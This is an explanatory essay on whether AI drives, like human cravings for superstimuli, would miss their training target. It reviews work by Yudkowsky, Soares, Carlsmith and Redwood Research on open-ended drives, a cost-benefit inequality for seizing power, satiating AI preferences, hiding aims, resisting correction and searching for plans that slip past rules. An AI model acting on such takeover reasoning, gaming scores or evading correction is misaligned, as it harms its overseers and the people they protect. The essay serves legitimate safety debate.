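This kind of satiation pushes people towards variety, which can lead them to eat more. *Sensory specific satiety* cites a study in which people ate 60 per cent more when a meal had four courses instead of one. Embling and colleagues combined 39 comparisons from 30 studies and found that variety increased intake by about 0.4 standard deviations. The results differed widely between studies, many of which had a high risk of bias.

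A cook can also build variety into a single food. *How the Sea Salt Chocolate Cookie Became a Thing* suggests that contrasting flavours may keep renewing a food's appeal while someone eats it. It cites an experiment in which rats ate more of the same diet when it came with different smells. If variety renews an animal's appetite, its strongest superstimulus might be a changing series of foods rather than a single extremely sweet food.

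### Rewards that depend on a set point

Hunger also depends on how much energy the body already has. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) models this with *set points*, the ideal levels of things the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature. The further the body is from its set points, the stronger the overall drive *D*. An outcome is rewarding to the extent that it lowers *D*.

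In their formula, *D* is found by raising each gap to the power *n*, adding the results and taking the *m*-th root. With *n* = 4, *m* = 2 and only one need, *D* is the gap squared. Suppose an animal is 6 units short of energy and a portion of food supplies 3. The first portion lowers *D* from 36 to 9, a reward of 27. The second lowers it from 9 to 0, a reward of 9. A third would take the animal 3 units past its set point and raise *D* back to 9, for a reward of −9.

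The animal can't wait for digestion to tell it what a portion was worth, so Keramati and Gutkin assume that it estimates the energy from taste and smell. They explain the appeal of saccharin, another artificial sweetener, as an overestimate. In the example, suppose a sweetener tastes like 3 units of energy but supplies none:

| Portion | Reward from food | Reward from sweetener |
|---|---|---|
| First | 27 | 27 |
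| Second | 9 | 27 |
| Third | −9 | 27 |

The sweetener never reduces the animal's energy deficit, so it never loses its appeal. Satiation therefore doesn't protect against a decoupled stimulus unless something corrects the animal's estimate of how much the stimulus will reduce the deficit. Keramati and Gutkin allow for such learning, and the mice that switched from sweetener to sugar could learn from a gut signal.

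An older experiment they cite supports the distinction between estimated and actual effects. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered it straight to the stomach. But when they received water by both routes, they stopped after the same total amount, whatever the proportions.

Drives also compete in the model, so a strong need can reduce the reward for meeting a weaker one, much as hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water. If it has no other need, drinking enough to close the gap has a reward of 9. If it is also 6 units short of energy, the same drink reduces *D* only from √(6⁴ + 3⁴) ≈ 37.1 to 36, so the reward is 1.1.

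To account for overeating, Keramati and Gutkin give very palatable food a bonus that doesn't depend on hunger. In their simulations, an agent given such food settled above its set point. The set point still limits overeating. With a bonus of 5 per one-unit bite, the animal in the example would stop after eating 2 units too many, because the next bite would raise *D* by as much as the bonus. But they added the bonus to reproduce overeating, so the simulation isn't independent evidence for the bonus.

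Satiation can prolong contact with a superstimulus. *Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) describes a simulated agent that looks for ways to meet its needs and stays with each source until it has had enough. One version of the simulation adds sources of "belonging" that attract the agent more but satisfy it more slowly, to represent products engineered for engagement. Lehman hypothesizes that the agent will spend more time on these and flourish less. If a source satisfies a need a tenth as fast, the agent must stay at least ten times as long.

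### When enjoyment fades but the wish to continue grows

Psychologists distinguish *liking* an experience from *wanting* to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep pursuing things they enjoy less and less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether this happens with companionable chatbots.

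Researchers altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model, to make it more or less relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking version joked, confided in users and claimed to have feelings. The researchers could vary this behaviour from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (extremely warm). For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

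After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. They rated the two about equally helpful.

Attachment showed a different pattern. Participants' weekly ratings of how sad they felt when the conversations ended rose in all groups, and faster with the warm versions, although most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Afterwards, users of the warm versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Among 1,506 other people who had only one conversation, the version made no significant difference to that inclination a month later.

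Kirk and colleagues classified 23 per cent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person will show this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one. Using a warm version for a month brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health.

These findings rest mostly on self-reports. Participants also had a fixed daily conversation, so the trial can't show whether they would have used the chatbot more and more if free to choose. In the one behavioural test, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. On average, users of warm and cold versions did so about equally often.

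Appeal and attachment both peaked when the chatbot's warmth was about +0.5 and were lower at +1, so this is another response that falls off when the stimulus becomes too extreme. The typical model released in 2025 had a warmth of about +0.28. Developers usually collect ratings after single conversations, when a warm chatbot is at its most appealing, so those ratings overestimate how much people will like it later.

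The trial weakens the objection that people soon tire of superstimuli. The argument from sucralose depends on what an agent seeks, and a person may keep seeking an experience after tiring of it.

### One open-ended drive among many

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect satiation to limit an AI. They argue in the fifth chapter of their book, which Carlsmith quotes, that in a large mix of preferences "at least one is likely to be open-ended". The AI could then always satisfy that preference slightly better by using more matter and energy.

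Suppose an AI has a million units of resources, a thousand drives that need only one unit each, and one drive that can always use more. The thousand drives use 1,000 units in total, and the other 999,000, or 99.9 per cent, go to the last drive. This can happen even if the last drive is so weak that it loses every direct conflict with the others.

An AI could use more resources even after a drive is satisfied. If it already has the one unit it wants, it might use other resources to guard that unit, raising its chance of keeping it from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that an AI could use more resources to get what it wants more reliably.

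The chance that at least one of an AI's drives will be open-ended depends on how many it has. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical AI that wants 200 different things. If each drive independently had a 1 per cent chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. With five drives it would be about 5 per cent. Carlsmith finds no strong argument in the book that an AI will have many different drives, and suggests it might care only about some odd version of reward. That single drive could itself be open-ended.

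Carlsmith's main objection is that an AI may have an open-ended drive and not act on it. Many people would always like more money but don't rob banks, partly because they object to robbery and partly because they might go to prison. He calls the corresponding motives in an AI *inhibition* (an aversion to the means) and *failure aversion*.

A rough inequality shows how these motives interact. Let *A* be what an AI would gain by seizing power, compared with what it can get without doing so. Let *p* be its chance of success, *I* its aversion to the means and *F* the cost of failure. It will try only if

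*pA* > *I* + (1 − *p*)*F*

Suppose *A* is 10, *I* is 5 and *F* is 100. With a 90 per cent chance of success, the left side is 9 and the right side is 15, so the AI won't try. With a 99 per cent chance, the left side is 9.9 and the right side is 6, so it will. As success becomes certain, the fear of failure falls to zero, leaving only the aversion to the means on the right side.

Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume that taking over would have practically no downside for the AI, so even a small benefit would be reason enough to do it. This may be true of a superintelligence, but he thinks it is much less likely for AI systems of intermediate ability, especially if people restrict what they can do. It is also unclear whether an aversion to certain actions would hold in a far more powerful AI.

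He is more worried that developers will create ambitious AI on purpose, because they want systems that pursue results in the world over long periods. He sees a commercial reason to build AI that plans over years, but no clear one to build AI that wants to shape the whole future.

### Giving an AI what it cheaply wants

Developers could also lower *A* by making an AI more content with what it gets from cooperating. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends doing this by giving AI systems nearly everything they want that takes few resources to provide, as long as they aren't caught undermining their developers.

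The proposal's author compares such preferences to hunger. A good person can be hungry, but almost anyone would steal if that were the only way to eat. Similarly, an AI with a drive towards high scores might hide flaws in its work to get them. The developers could instead give it the high score. If the AI wanted the score to change its weights, they could train a copy of it on that score and never use the copy.

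To find out how much reward is enough, developers would offer the AI a real choice between a guaranteed reward and a 99 per cent chance of whatever it wants most among things that are easy to provide, with a neutral outcome otherwise. They would adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI was indifferent between the two options, then keep giving it that amount while it cooperated.

In theory, an AI with only easily satisfied preferences would then rebel only if its chance of success were greater than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep satisfying them. It would need a chance of more than 99 per cent if it were fully confident, but only about 89 per cent if it were 90 per cent confident. The method therefore depends heavily on the AI trusting the developers.

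The author also admits that satiation won't keep an AI under control once it is vastly more powerful than humanity. Satiation may also make an AI lazier, and training the AI to work harder could teach it to be dissatisfied with small payments. Ambitious preferences could also remain. If 90 per cent of an AI's unwanted motivation can be satisfied with small payments and 10 per cent is ambitious, satisfying the first part leaves the ambitious part largely determining what the AI does, although the AI would still have its payments to lose. Governments face the same problem, the author says, because people who aren't struggling to find food have more time to organise a rebellion.

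Finding out what an AI wants may be the hardest part. When the author tried a version of the choice on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own, though in one trial it reluctantly chose a donation to charity. The euphoric images would be easy to provide as a reward, but offering them had little effect on what models agreed to do.

Redwood Research has a plausible plan for an AI that can't yet defeat its developers and whose unwanted drives are mostly satiable. The plan doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about a superintelligence with an open-ended drive.

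### Dieting and the experience machine

People also limit their drives by thinking about them. A dieter may crave cake and wish the craving were weaker, and some people take drugs such as semaglutide to reduce their appetite. A craving lacks *reflective endorsement* when the person who has it doesn't approve of it after thinking about it.

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a more extreme test, a machine that could give people any experiences they liked and make them seem completely real. Most people say they wouldn't plug in. Nozick thought this showed that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. If he was right, reflection protects people from what may be the strongest possible superstimulus.

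In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine that they were already living in Nozick's experience machine and could unplug. Their answers suggest that people dislike giving up the life they have had so far, whether real or virtual. This is an example of *status quo bias*, a preference for keeping things as they are. De Brigard concludes that refusing to enter the machine isn't evidence that people value contact with reality. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as a possible cause and points out that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning in simulated experiences.

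Smith objected in 2011 that the experiments used small groups and that De Brigard's scenarios treated relationships differently from Nozick's, so a person might stay in the machine to keep their friends rather than out of a general dislike of change. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, accepts that status quo bias distorts answers to Nozick's question, but argues that it and other irrelevant factors also distort answers to the proposed replacements. He ran several experiments to develop a less biased version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* lists moral concerns among the reasons people may not imagine the case as Nozick intended.

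All these studies are about an imaginary machine, so they are weak evidence of what people would do with a real one. If De Brigard is right, the protection is also fairly accidental, because people refuse the machine out of attachment to the life they already have, and the same attachment would keep someone who grew up in the machine from leaving.

### Whether an AI would correct its own drives

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a capable AI would reflect on its drives and probably change some of them. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, also from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that it would fix whatever its existing preferences led it to consider a flaw. A serial killer who became more intelligent and disciplined would probably become more dangerous rather than kinder.

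They distinguish mistaken beliefs from strange aims. An AI that kept misjudging biology experiments would have a reason to correct its beliefs, because accurate predictions help with almost any aim. It would have no similar reason to correct an aim that only its makers thought strange.

They apply this to satiation as well. In their example, an AI that wants the tastiest possible cheesecake has a billion galaxies to work with. It might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then use all the other galaxies to make the best one over and over. It explores to find the best recipe and has no use for boredom once it has found it. An AI that didn't start with something like sensory-specific satiety would therefore have no reason to add it.

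Reflection could remove drives that people would want an AI to keep. Humans like being curious. An AI that had a drive to explore but didn't value the drive itself might replace it with a calculation of how useful each piece of information would be.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think small accidents could decide which drives survive. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they mention people who trace their adult outlook to a thought they had at about age six, and who doubt they would have had it on another day.

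Whether small differences grow depends on how an AI revises itself. Suppose two drives start with 51 and 49 per cent of the influence over its choices, and each revision squares the ratio between them. After six revisions, the stronger drive has about 93 per cent. If the starting shares were swapped, the other drive would dominate. But if each revision brought the shares closer together, the initial difference would disappear. Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to think the first kind of process is possible, but not that it is more likely than the second.

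### What human reflection favours

Human behaviour mostly supports the claim that agents judge their drives by standards they already have. Reflection sometimes leads people to treat their bodies better by eating less sugar, exercising or quitting smoking, because they already cared about their health. It seldom leads them to have as many children as possible, because they never cared about spreading their genes.

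Reflection might therefore bring an AI back towards its training target if the AI already cared about something close to that target. Unlike natural selection, developers can try to train the standards an AI uses when it reflects, as well as its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues did something like this when they trained Claude on careful ethical advice, and its behaviour improved in situations the training hadn't covered. Their experiments didn't let the model choose how to change itself, though, so we don't know whether those standards would survive if it could.

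Human values can also change more deeply than the comparison with a self-endorsing aim suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares mention people who were once indifferent to slavery and came to think it mattered. People may also grow fond of something that began as a means, such as a familiar drive to the shops. Yudkowsky and Soares take both changes as further evidence that an AI's eventual values will be hard to predict. The examples also show that an agent can come to care about something new, which leaves some room for reflection to help.

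### Tests on language models

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would revise their preferences after examining them. The study looked for *preference cycles*, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone could exploit such a cycle by charging the model a small fee for each exchange until it held its original option again.

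The researchers used Dominion, a card game in which players build a deck. They drew 50 random sets of six cards and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which card in each pair they would rather have. They then showed each model any cycles in its answers and asked whether to remove them. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5. It also chose to remove them every time, under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5 did not.

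In another experiment, the models had to start solving an equation by a method that wouldn't work. The researchers interrupted at intervals to ask the models whether to change method. GPT-4 became more likely to say yes shortly before the point where it switched, but GPT-3.5 did not. Lucassen and colleagues worry that an AI good at reconsidering failed plans might eventually reconsider the goals behind them, including those its developers gave it.

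Both models are now several generations old, and the card game tests something narrower than a change of values. Dominion has a clear aim, so a cycle in preferences among its cards is more like a mistake about how to win. Almost any capable agent would want to fix that kind of mistake, according to Yudkowsky and Soares's distinction. The result doesn't show that GPT-4 would give up an aim it had been pursuing consistently.

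Asking a model directly is even less informative. In the summer of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares asked ChatGPT how it would like to be different, and it said it would like a better memory of past conversations and a better sense of people's emotions. They give this answer little weight because language models will also say that they are hungry. A better test would be to tell a model what its developers intended, let it choose among several kinds of further training, and measure whether its choice brought its behaviour closer to that intention.

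## Whether a missed target must end badly for people

The last step of the argument from sucralose is that a superintelligence whose drives missed their target would create a world containing almost nothing people value. The miss alone doesn't establish this. People who drink sucralose still eat proper meals and have children, so a drive can miss its target without doing the target much damage.

### One missing value

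*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) gives the main reason for expecting disaster. Human values have many parts, and Yudkowsky argues that losing even one of certain parts would leave the future worthless. He imagines a mind with nearly every human value except boredom, our dislike of repetition. It would find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of helping a friend or making a discovery, but not care whether either had really happened. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible.

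*Complexity of value* compares nearly hitting the target to dialling a phone number. Getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend.

Whether values work like digits depends on how they combine. Suppose a world gets a score from 0 to 1 on each of ten things people value, and an AI secures a 1 on nine of them but lets the tenth fall to 0. The world's worth is 0.9 if it is the average of the scores, but 0 if it is their product. Yudkowsky claims only that some values work like the product. A world without music could still be very good, while a world without consciousness probably couldn't. In his earlier essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace's similar point that Yudkowsky's examples are all rather specific ways of being slightly wrong.

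Some readers doubt that a capable mind could lack boredom, since looking for new information helps with almost any goal. Yudkowsky replies in *In Praise of Boredom* that people now want novelty for its own sake, whatever first made it useful. An AI could instead explore only as much as was useful, like the one that stops looking once it has perfected its cheesecake recipe.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that engineers skilled enough to build one could almost surely also keep it from acting before they had finished. In a recent comment quoted by Carlsmith, Yudkowsky says the book puts little weight on fragility because current methods are too crude to come that close. He expects an AI's values to be partly right in familiar situations, but he expects the outcome it most prefers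 to be far from what the developers hoped for. The novelty example therefore illustrates how little a near miss might be worth, while the forecast assumes a much wider miss.

### People as a test case

The general argument for fragility is that slightly wrong values lead to much the same choices as the right ones when the options are familiar, but the choices diverge as the options multiply. The best outcome according to the wrong values might then be no better, judged by the right ones, than an outcome picked at random. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because nobody has said exactly when and why the choices diverge.

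The argument also applies to people, whose values differ slightly. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. They agree about most everyday questions. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might leave it empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept the endlessly repeated experience that Yudkowsky considers worthless. Taken far enough, the argument would give you reason to distrust your later self, because a book may have changed your mind by then.

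Carlsmith doesn't go that far. He thinks a great many people would do much better with the universe than an AI that filled it with paperclips. If so, some differences in values are harmless even when an agent gets everything it wants. A defender of the argument can answer that AI systems differ from people far more than people differ from one another. That answer makes the conclusion depend on how large the difference is, so the claim that any slight error is fatal no longer supports it.

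Carlsmith also notes that some kinds of values avoid the problem entirely. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering would be content with many different futures. An agent that gives some weight to what others want would leave room for them, though it might still need to give that weight in the right way.

### From berries to ice cream

One reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expects an AI's preferences to shift only modestly, because human ones did, and to end up weird but not utterly bizarre. Our ancestors liked sweet berries and we like ice cream, which is a little odd but not extraordinarily alien, and nobody wants to eat jet fuel. The reviewer would consider the result truly alien if people devoted their lives to eating as much sugar as a body can survive.

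A reader replied that we call ice cream normal because humans like it. An agent will usually find its own tastes reasonable, so its opinion is a poor measure of how far they have moved from the training target. Judged against the target itself, contraception and sucralose are much stranger than ice cream. In the comparison with AI, people correspond to the target. Mink, the chatbot in Yudkowsky and Soares's stories, might find replacing human conversation partners with synthetic ones as modest a change as we find ice cream.

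The reviewer still has a point about the total damage. There were probably a few million humans before farming, and there are now more than eight billion, despite contraception and sucralose. By natural selection's standard, the misses have done little damage so far. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that people are still far from being able to get whatever they most want. Human history is therefore good evidence of what happens when an agent with moderate power has drives that miss their target, but much weaker evidence for an agent with almost unlimited power.

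### Caring a little

Even an AI with very strange preferences might care slightly about people. That could be enough to save them, because saving them would take few resources. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. The delay would lose the AI less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

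Let *c* be the share of everything the AI could have that it would give up by sparing people, and let *w* be the value it places on their survival, measured on the same scale. The AI spares people if *w* > *c*. If *c* is one billionth and *w* is one millionth, *w* is a thousand times *c*, so the AI spares them.

If *w* is zero, it makes no difference how little the AI would give up by sparing us. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* gives Yudkowsky's reply to people who think an indifferent AI would leave us some sunlight. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he won't send you $77 just because you ask. This is a good reply to people who argue only that the AI would give up very little, but it doesn't apply to an AI that cares about us slightly.

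For that case, Yudkowsky and Soares separately reply that the AI would probably care about the wrong thing. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they distinguish an AI that gives all human values a low weight from one that has a few human-like preferences mixed with others. People who want to preserve nature might still, if they could, remove the parasites and the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly want to change humans.

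A preference for "free people getting what they want" could also go wrong in many ways. The AI might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count all animals as people and make the world ideal for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

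The list shows many bad ways to care, but it doesn't show that training would be likely to produce one of them. In an exchange with Soares, Paul Christiano argued that ordinary kindness goes wrong less easily than the list suggests. Someone who tries to help a weaker creature and sees that it hates the help will usually try something else. An AI with that habit would avoid many of the outcomes on the list, because the people affected would object. Christiano also thinks humans would spend more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want, so such kindness can't be extremely rare among minds.

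Soares replied that people might agree to each of a series of small changes and end up with a result they would have refused at the start. But after the exchange, he leaned somewhat more towards thinking that an AI might keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them.

Another participant applied the idea of a superstimulus to kindness. An AI that cared about something human-like might care most about an exaggerated version of it, and find that version more deserving than any actual human. The participant speculated that for a language model, the exaggerated version could be a mind much better than ours at producing internet text. Checking whether people like the AI's help wouldn't prevent this preference unless its kindness, like a parent's love, was attached to the particular people who already exist.

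If misaligned AI systems took over, Greenblatt expects that about half of all people would die, with about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. Industrial expansion accounts for about 15 of those 25 percentage points, and the rest comes from killing during the takeover and from AI systems that actively want to kill or alter people. Any survivors would also have lost control of their future. Greenblatt thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. A reader who shared many of his intuitions put that likelihood at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, and the wide gap between the two estimates suggests that nobody has a good way to estimate this probability.

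### Refusing actions instead of steering the future

All these cases start with an AI that can already decide what happens to everyone. Carlsmith argues that developers don't need to build an AI that people could trust with that power. He accepts that an AI pursuing a long-term goal without limit would create a nearly worthless world unless its values were exactly right, or at least gave real weight to something that was. He adds that even perfect values wouldn't stop such an AI from taking over, though it would do good things afterwards.

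Carlsmith would rather have an AI that follows instructions and refuses to take certain actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. Yudkowsky calls an AI *corrigible* if it doesn't turn against the people in charge of it even though its values are imperfect. As Carlsmith understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is the better aim for now, but think attempts to build it will fail too.

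A refusal concerns what the agent itself is about to do. An honest person won't tell a lie today, even if telling the truth will lead them to tell five lies next week. Someone whose goal was to minimise lying would tell today's lie and, unlike the honest person, would have a reason to gain power over everyone else who might lie.

Carlsmith thinks such refusals can work even if the AI's concepts are a little strange. Suppose an AI avoids lies because of a concept he calls "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. People's ideas of honesty also differ in unusual cases, and we don't conclude that only one person can be trusted. The AI is dangerous only if the differences occur in situations where a lie would help it gain power.

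Carlsmith compares this to image classifiers. Adversarial examples show that a classifier doesn't recognise cats quite as people do, but it still classifies most new photographs correctly. An AI that follows instructions similarly has to sort possible actions into those that fit the instructions and those that don't. He suspects that recognising an unfamiliar cat requires a less accurate concept than making the most cat-like image possible, because only the second task pushes the concept to its extreme.

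Carlsmith thinks the book shows at most that an AI with alien drives will behave strangely in some situations. This would lead to catastrophe only if the AI actually met one of those situations and its strange behaviour there took the form of seeking power. He has seen arguments that value is fragile but no comparable argument that corrigibility is fragile.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI's willingness to let people change it, or corrigibility, as a kind of injury to the AI's ability to steer towards its goals. They expect corrigibility to be hard to maintain as the AI becomes more capable. This is a reason to expect pressure against corrigibility, but it doesn't show that a small flaw would be enough to destroy it.

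### Finding a way around the rules

The comparison with image classifiers is weakest where an AI has both rules and a long-term goal. Most photographs given to a classifier were not designed to fool it, but an AI pursuing a difficult goal will consider one plan after another, looking for one that its rules allow.

Suppose an AI's rules wrongly allow one in every million dangerous plans. If the errors are independent, the AI has about a 0.01 per cent chance of finding a plan it can use after considering 100 dangerous plans, but is almost certain to find one after considering 10 million. Researchers call this the *nearest unblocked neighbour* problem, and Carlsmith concedes that it is perhaps the main difficulty for his approach. If developers teach an AI not to lie, for instance, it may find a way to gain the same power without lying. The problem would arise even if the AI's rules matched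 human moral ideals exactly.

Developers could avoid it by building only AI systems without long-term goals, but Carlsmith expects them to want some that can, say, make money over ten years. He distinguishes an AI that wants the money from one that pursues it only because someone told it to. A new instruction should be enough to stop the second kind, because it doesn't want the money itself. A reader of his essay doubts that ordinary training would produce such an AI. An AI trained to finish tasks may come to treat an order to stop as one more obstacle, and its rules may be only superficial. The trading charter experiment gives some support to this worry, since the model could mostly ignore a principle it still claimed to prefer.

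The rules also need the right weight. An AI might ignore a weak rule against lying when the stakes were high enough. With an absolute rule, it might focus so much on the tiny chance that something it said would count as a lie that it became useless for anything else. An AI that would never lie might also build another AI that lied, or learn a new way of understanding the world in which its old concept of lying no longer clearly applied.

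### How much the AI can do, and who can stop it

These gaps matter most if an AI could take over easily and in many ways. It would then need only one route that its rules didn't cover and one open-ended drive that gave it a reason to take it. A less powerful AI has fewer routes to try and more to lose by failing, so the same imperfect rules might be enough to restrain it.

Carlsmith places most of his hope in AI systems of this intermediate kind. If they follow instructions about as reliably as today's chatbots, they could do much of the research needed to make their successors safe. Developers could also increase an AI's ability while it has no chance of taking over, then test it thoroughly at that level before giving it dangerous options. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to constantly face situations unlike its training, just because it is smarter and has more options. Carlsmith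 finds this plausible but thinks careful developers may be able to keep each step small.

Other AI systems could help catch one that misbehaves, provided they don't share its faults. Copies of one model have the same weights, so a plan that gets past one copy's rules may get past every copy's. Different models might catch more, since the euphoric images suggest that at least some quirks are specific to one model.

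Having several powerful AI systems doesn't by itself protect people. If none of the systems cares about people, how they divide the world makes little difference to people. Competition could even make things worse. Redwood Research describes an industrial race that AI systems can't agree to slow down, in which any system that spared people would fall behind. Carlsmith hasn't yet seen a strong explanation of why a balance of power would make imperfect values less dangerous, though many people expect it to.

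The kind of goal an AI has determines whether it would resist being stopped. If it cares only about how it handles the current request, it loses little when people correct it, and a mistake in an unusual case will usually be a bad answer that someone can fix. If it wants a particular long-term future, it could lose everything it wants when people correct it, so it has a reason to prevent correction or hide its aims until nobody can stop it.

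Carlsmith still thinks relying on a superintelligence to refuse power would be extremely dangerous if it had alien drives. He wants earlier AI systems to help find another way to build their successors before anyone has to take that risk.
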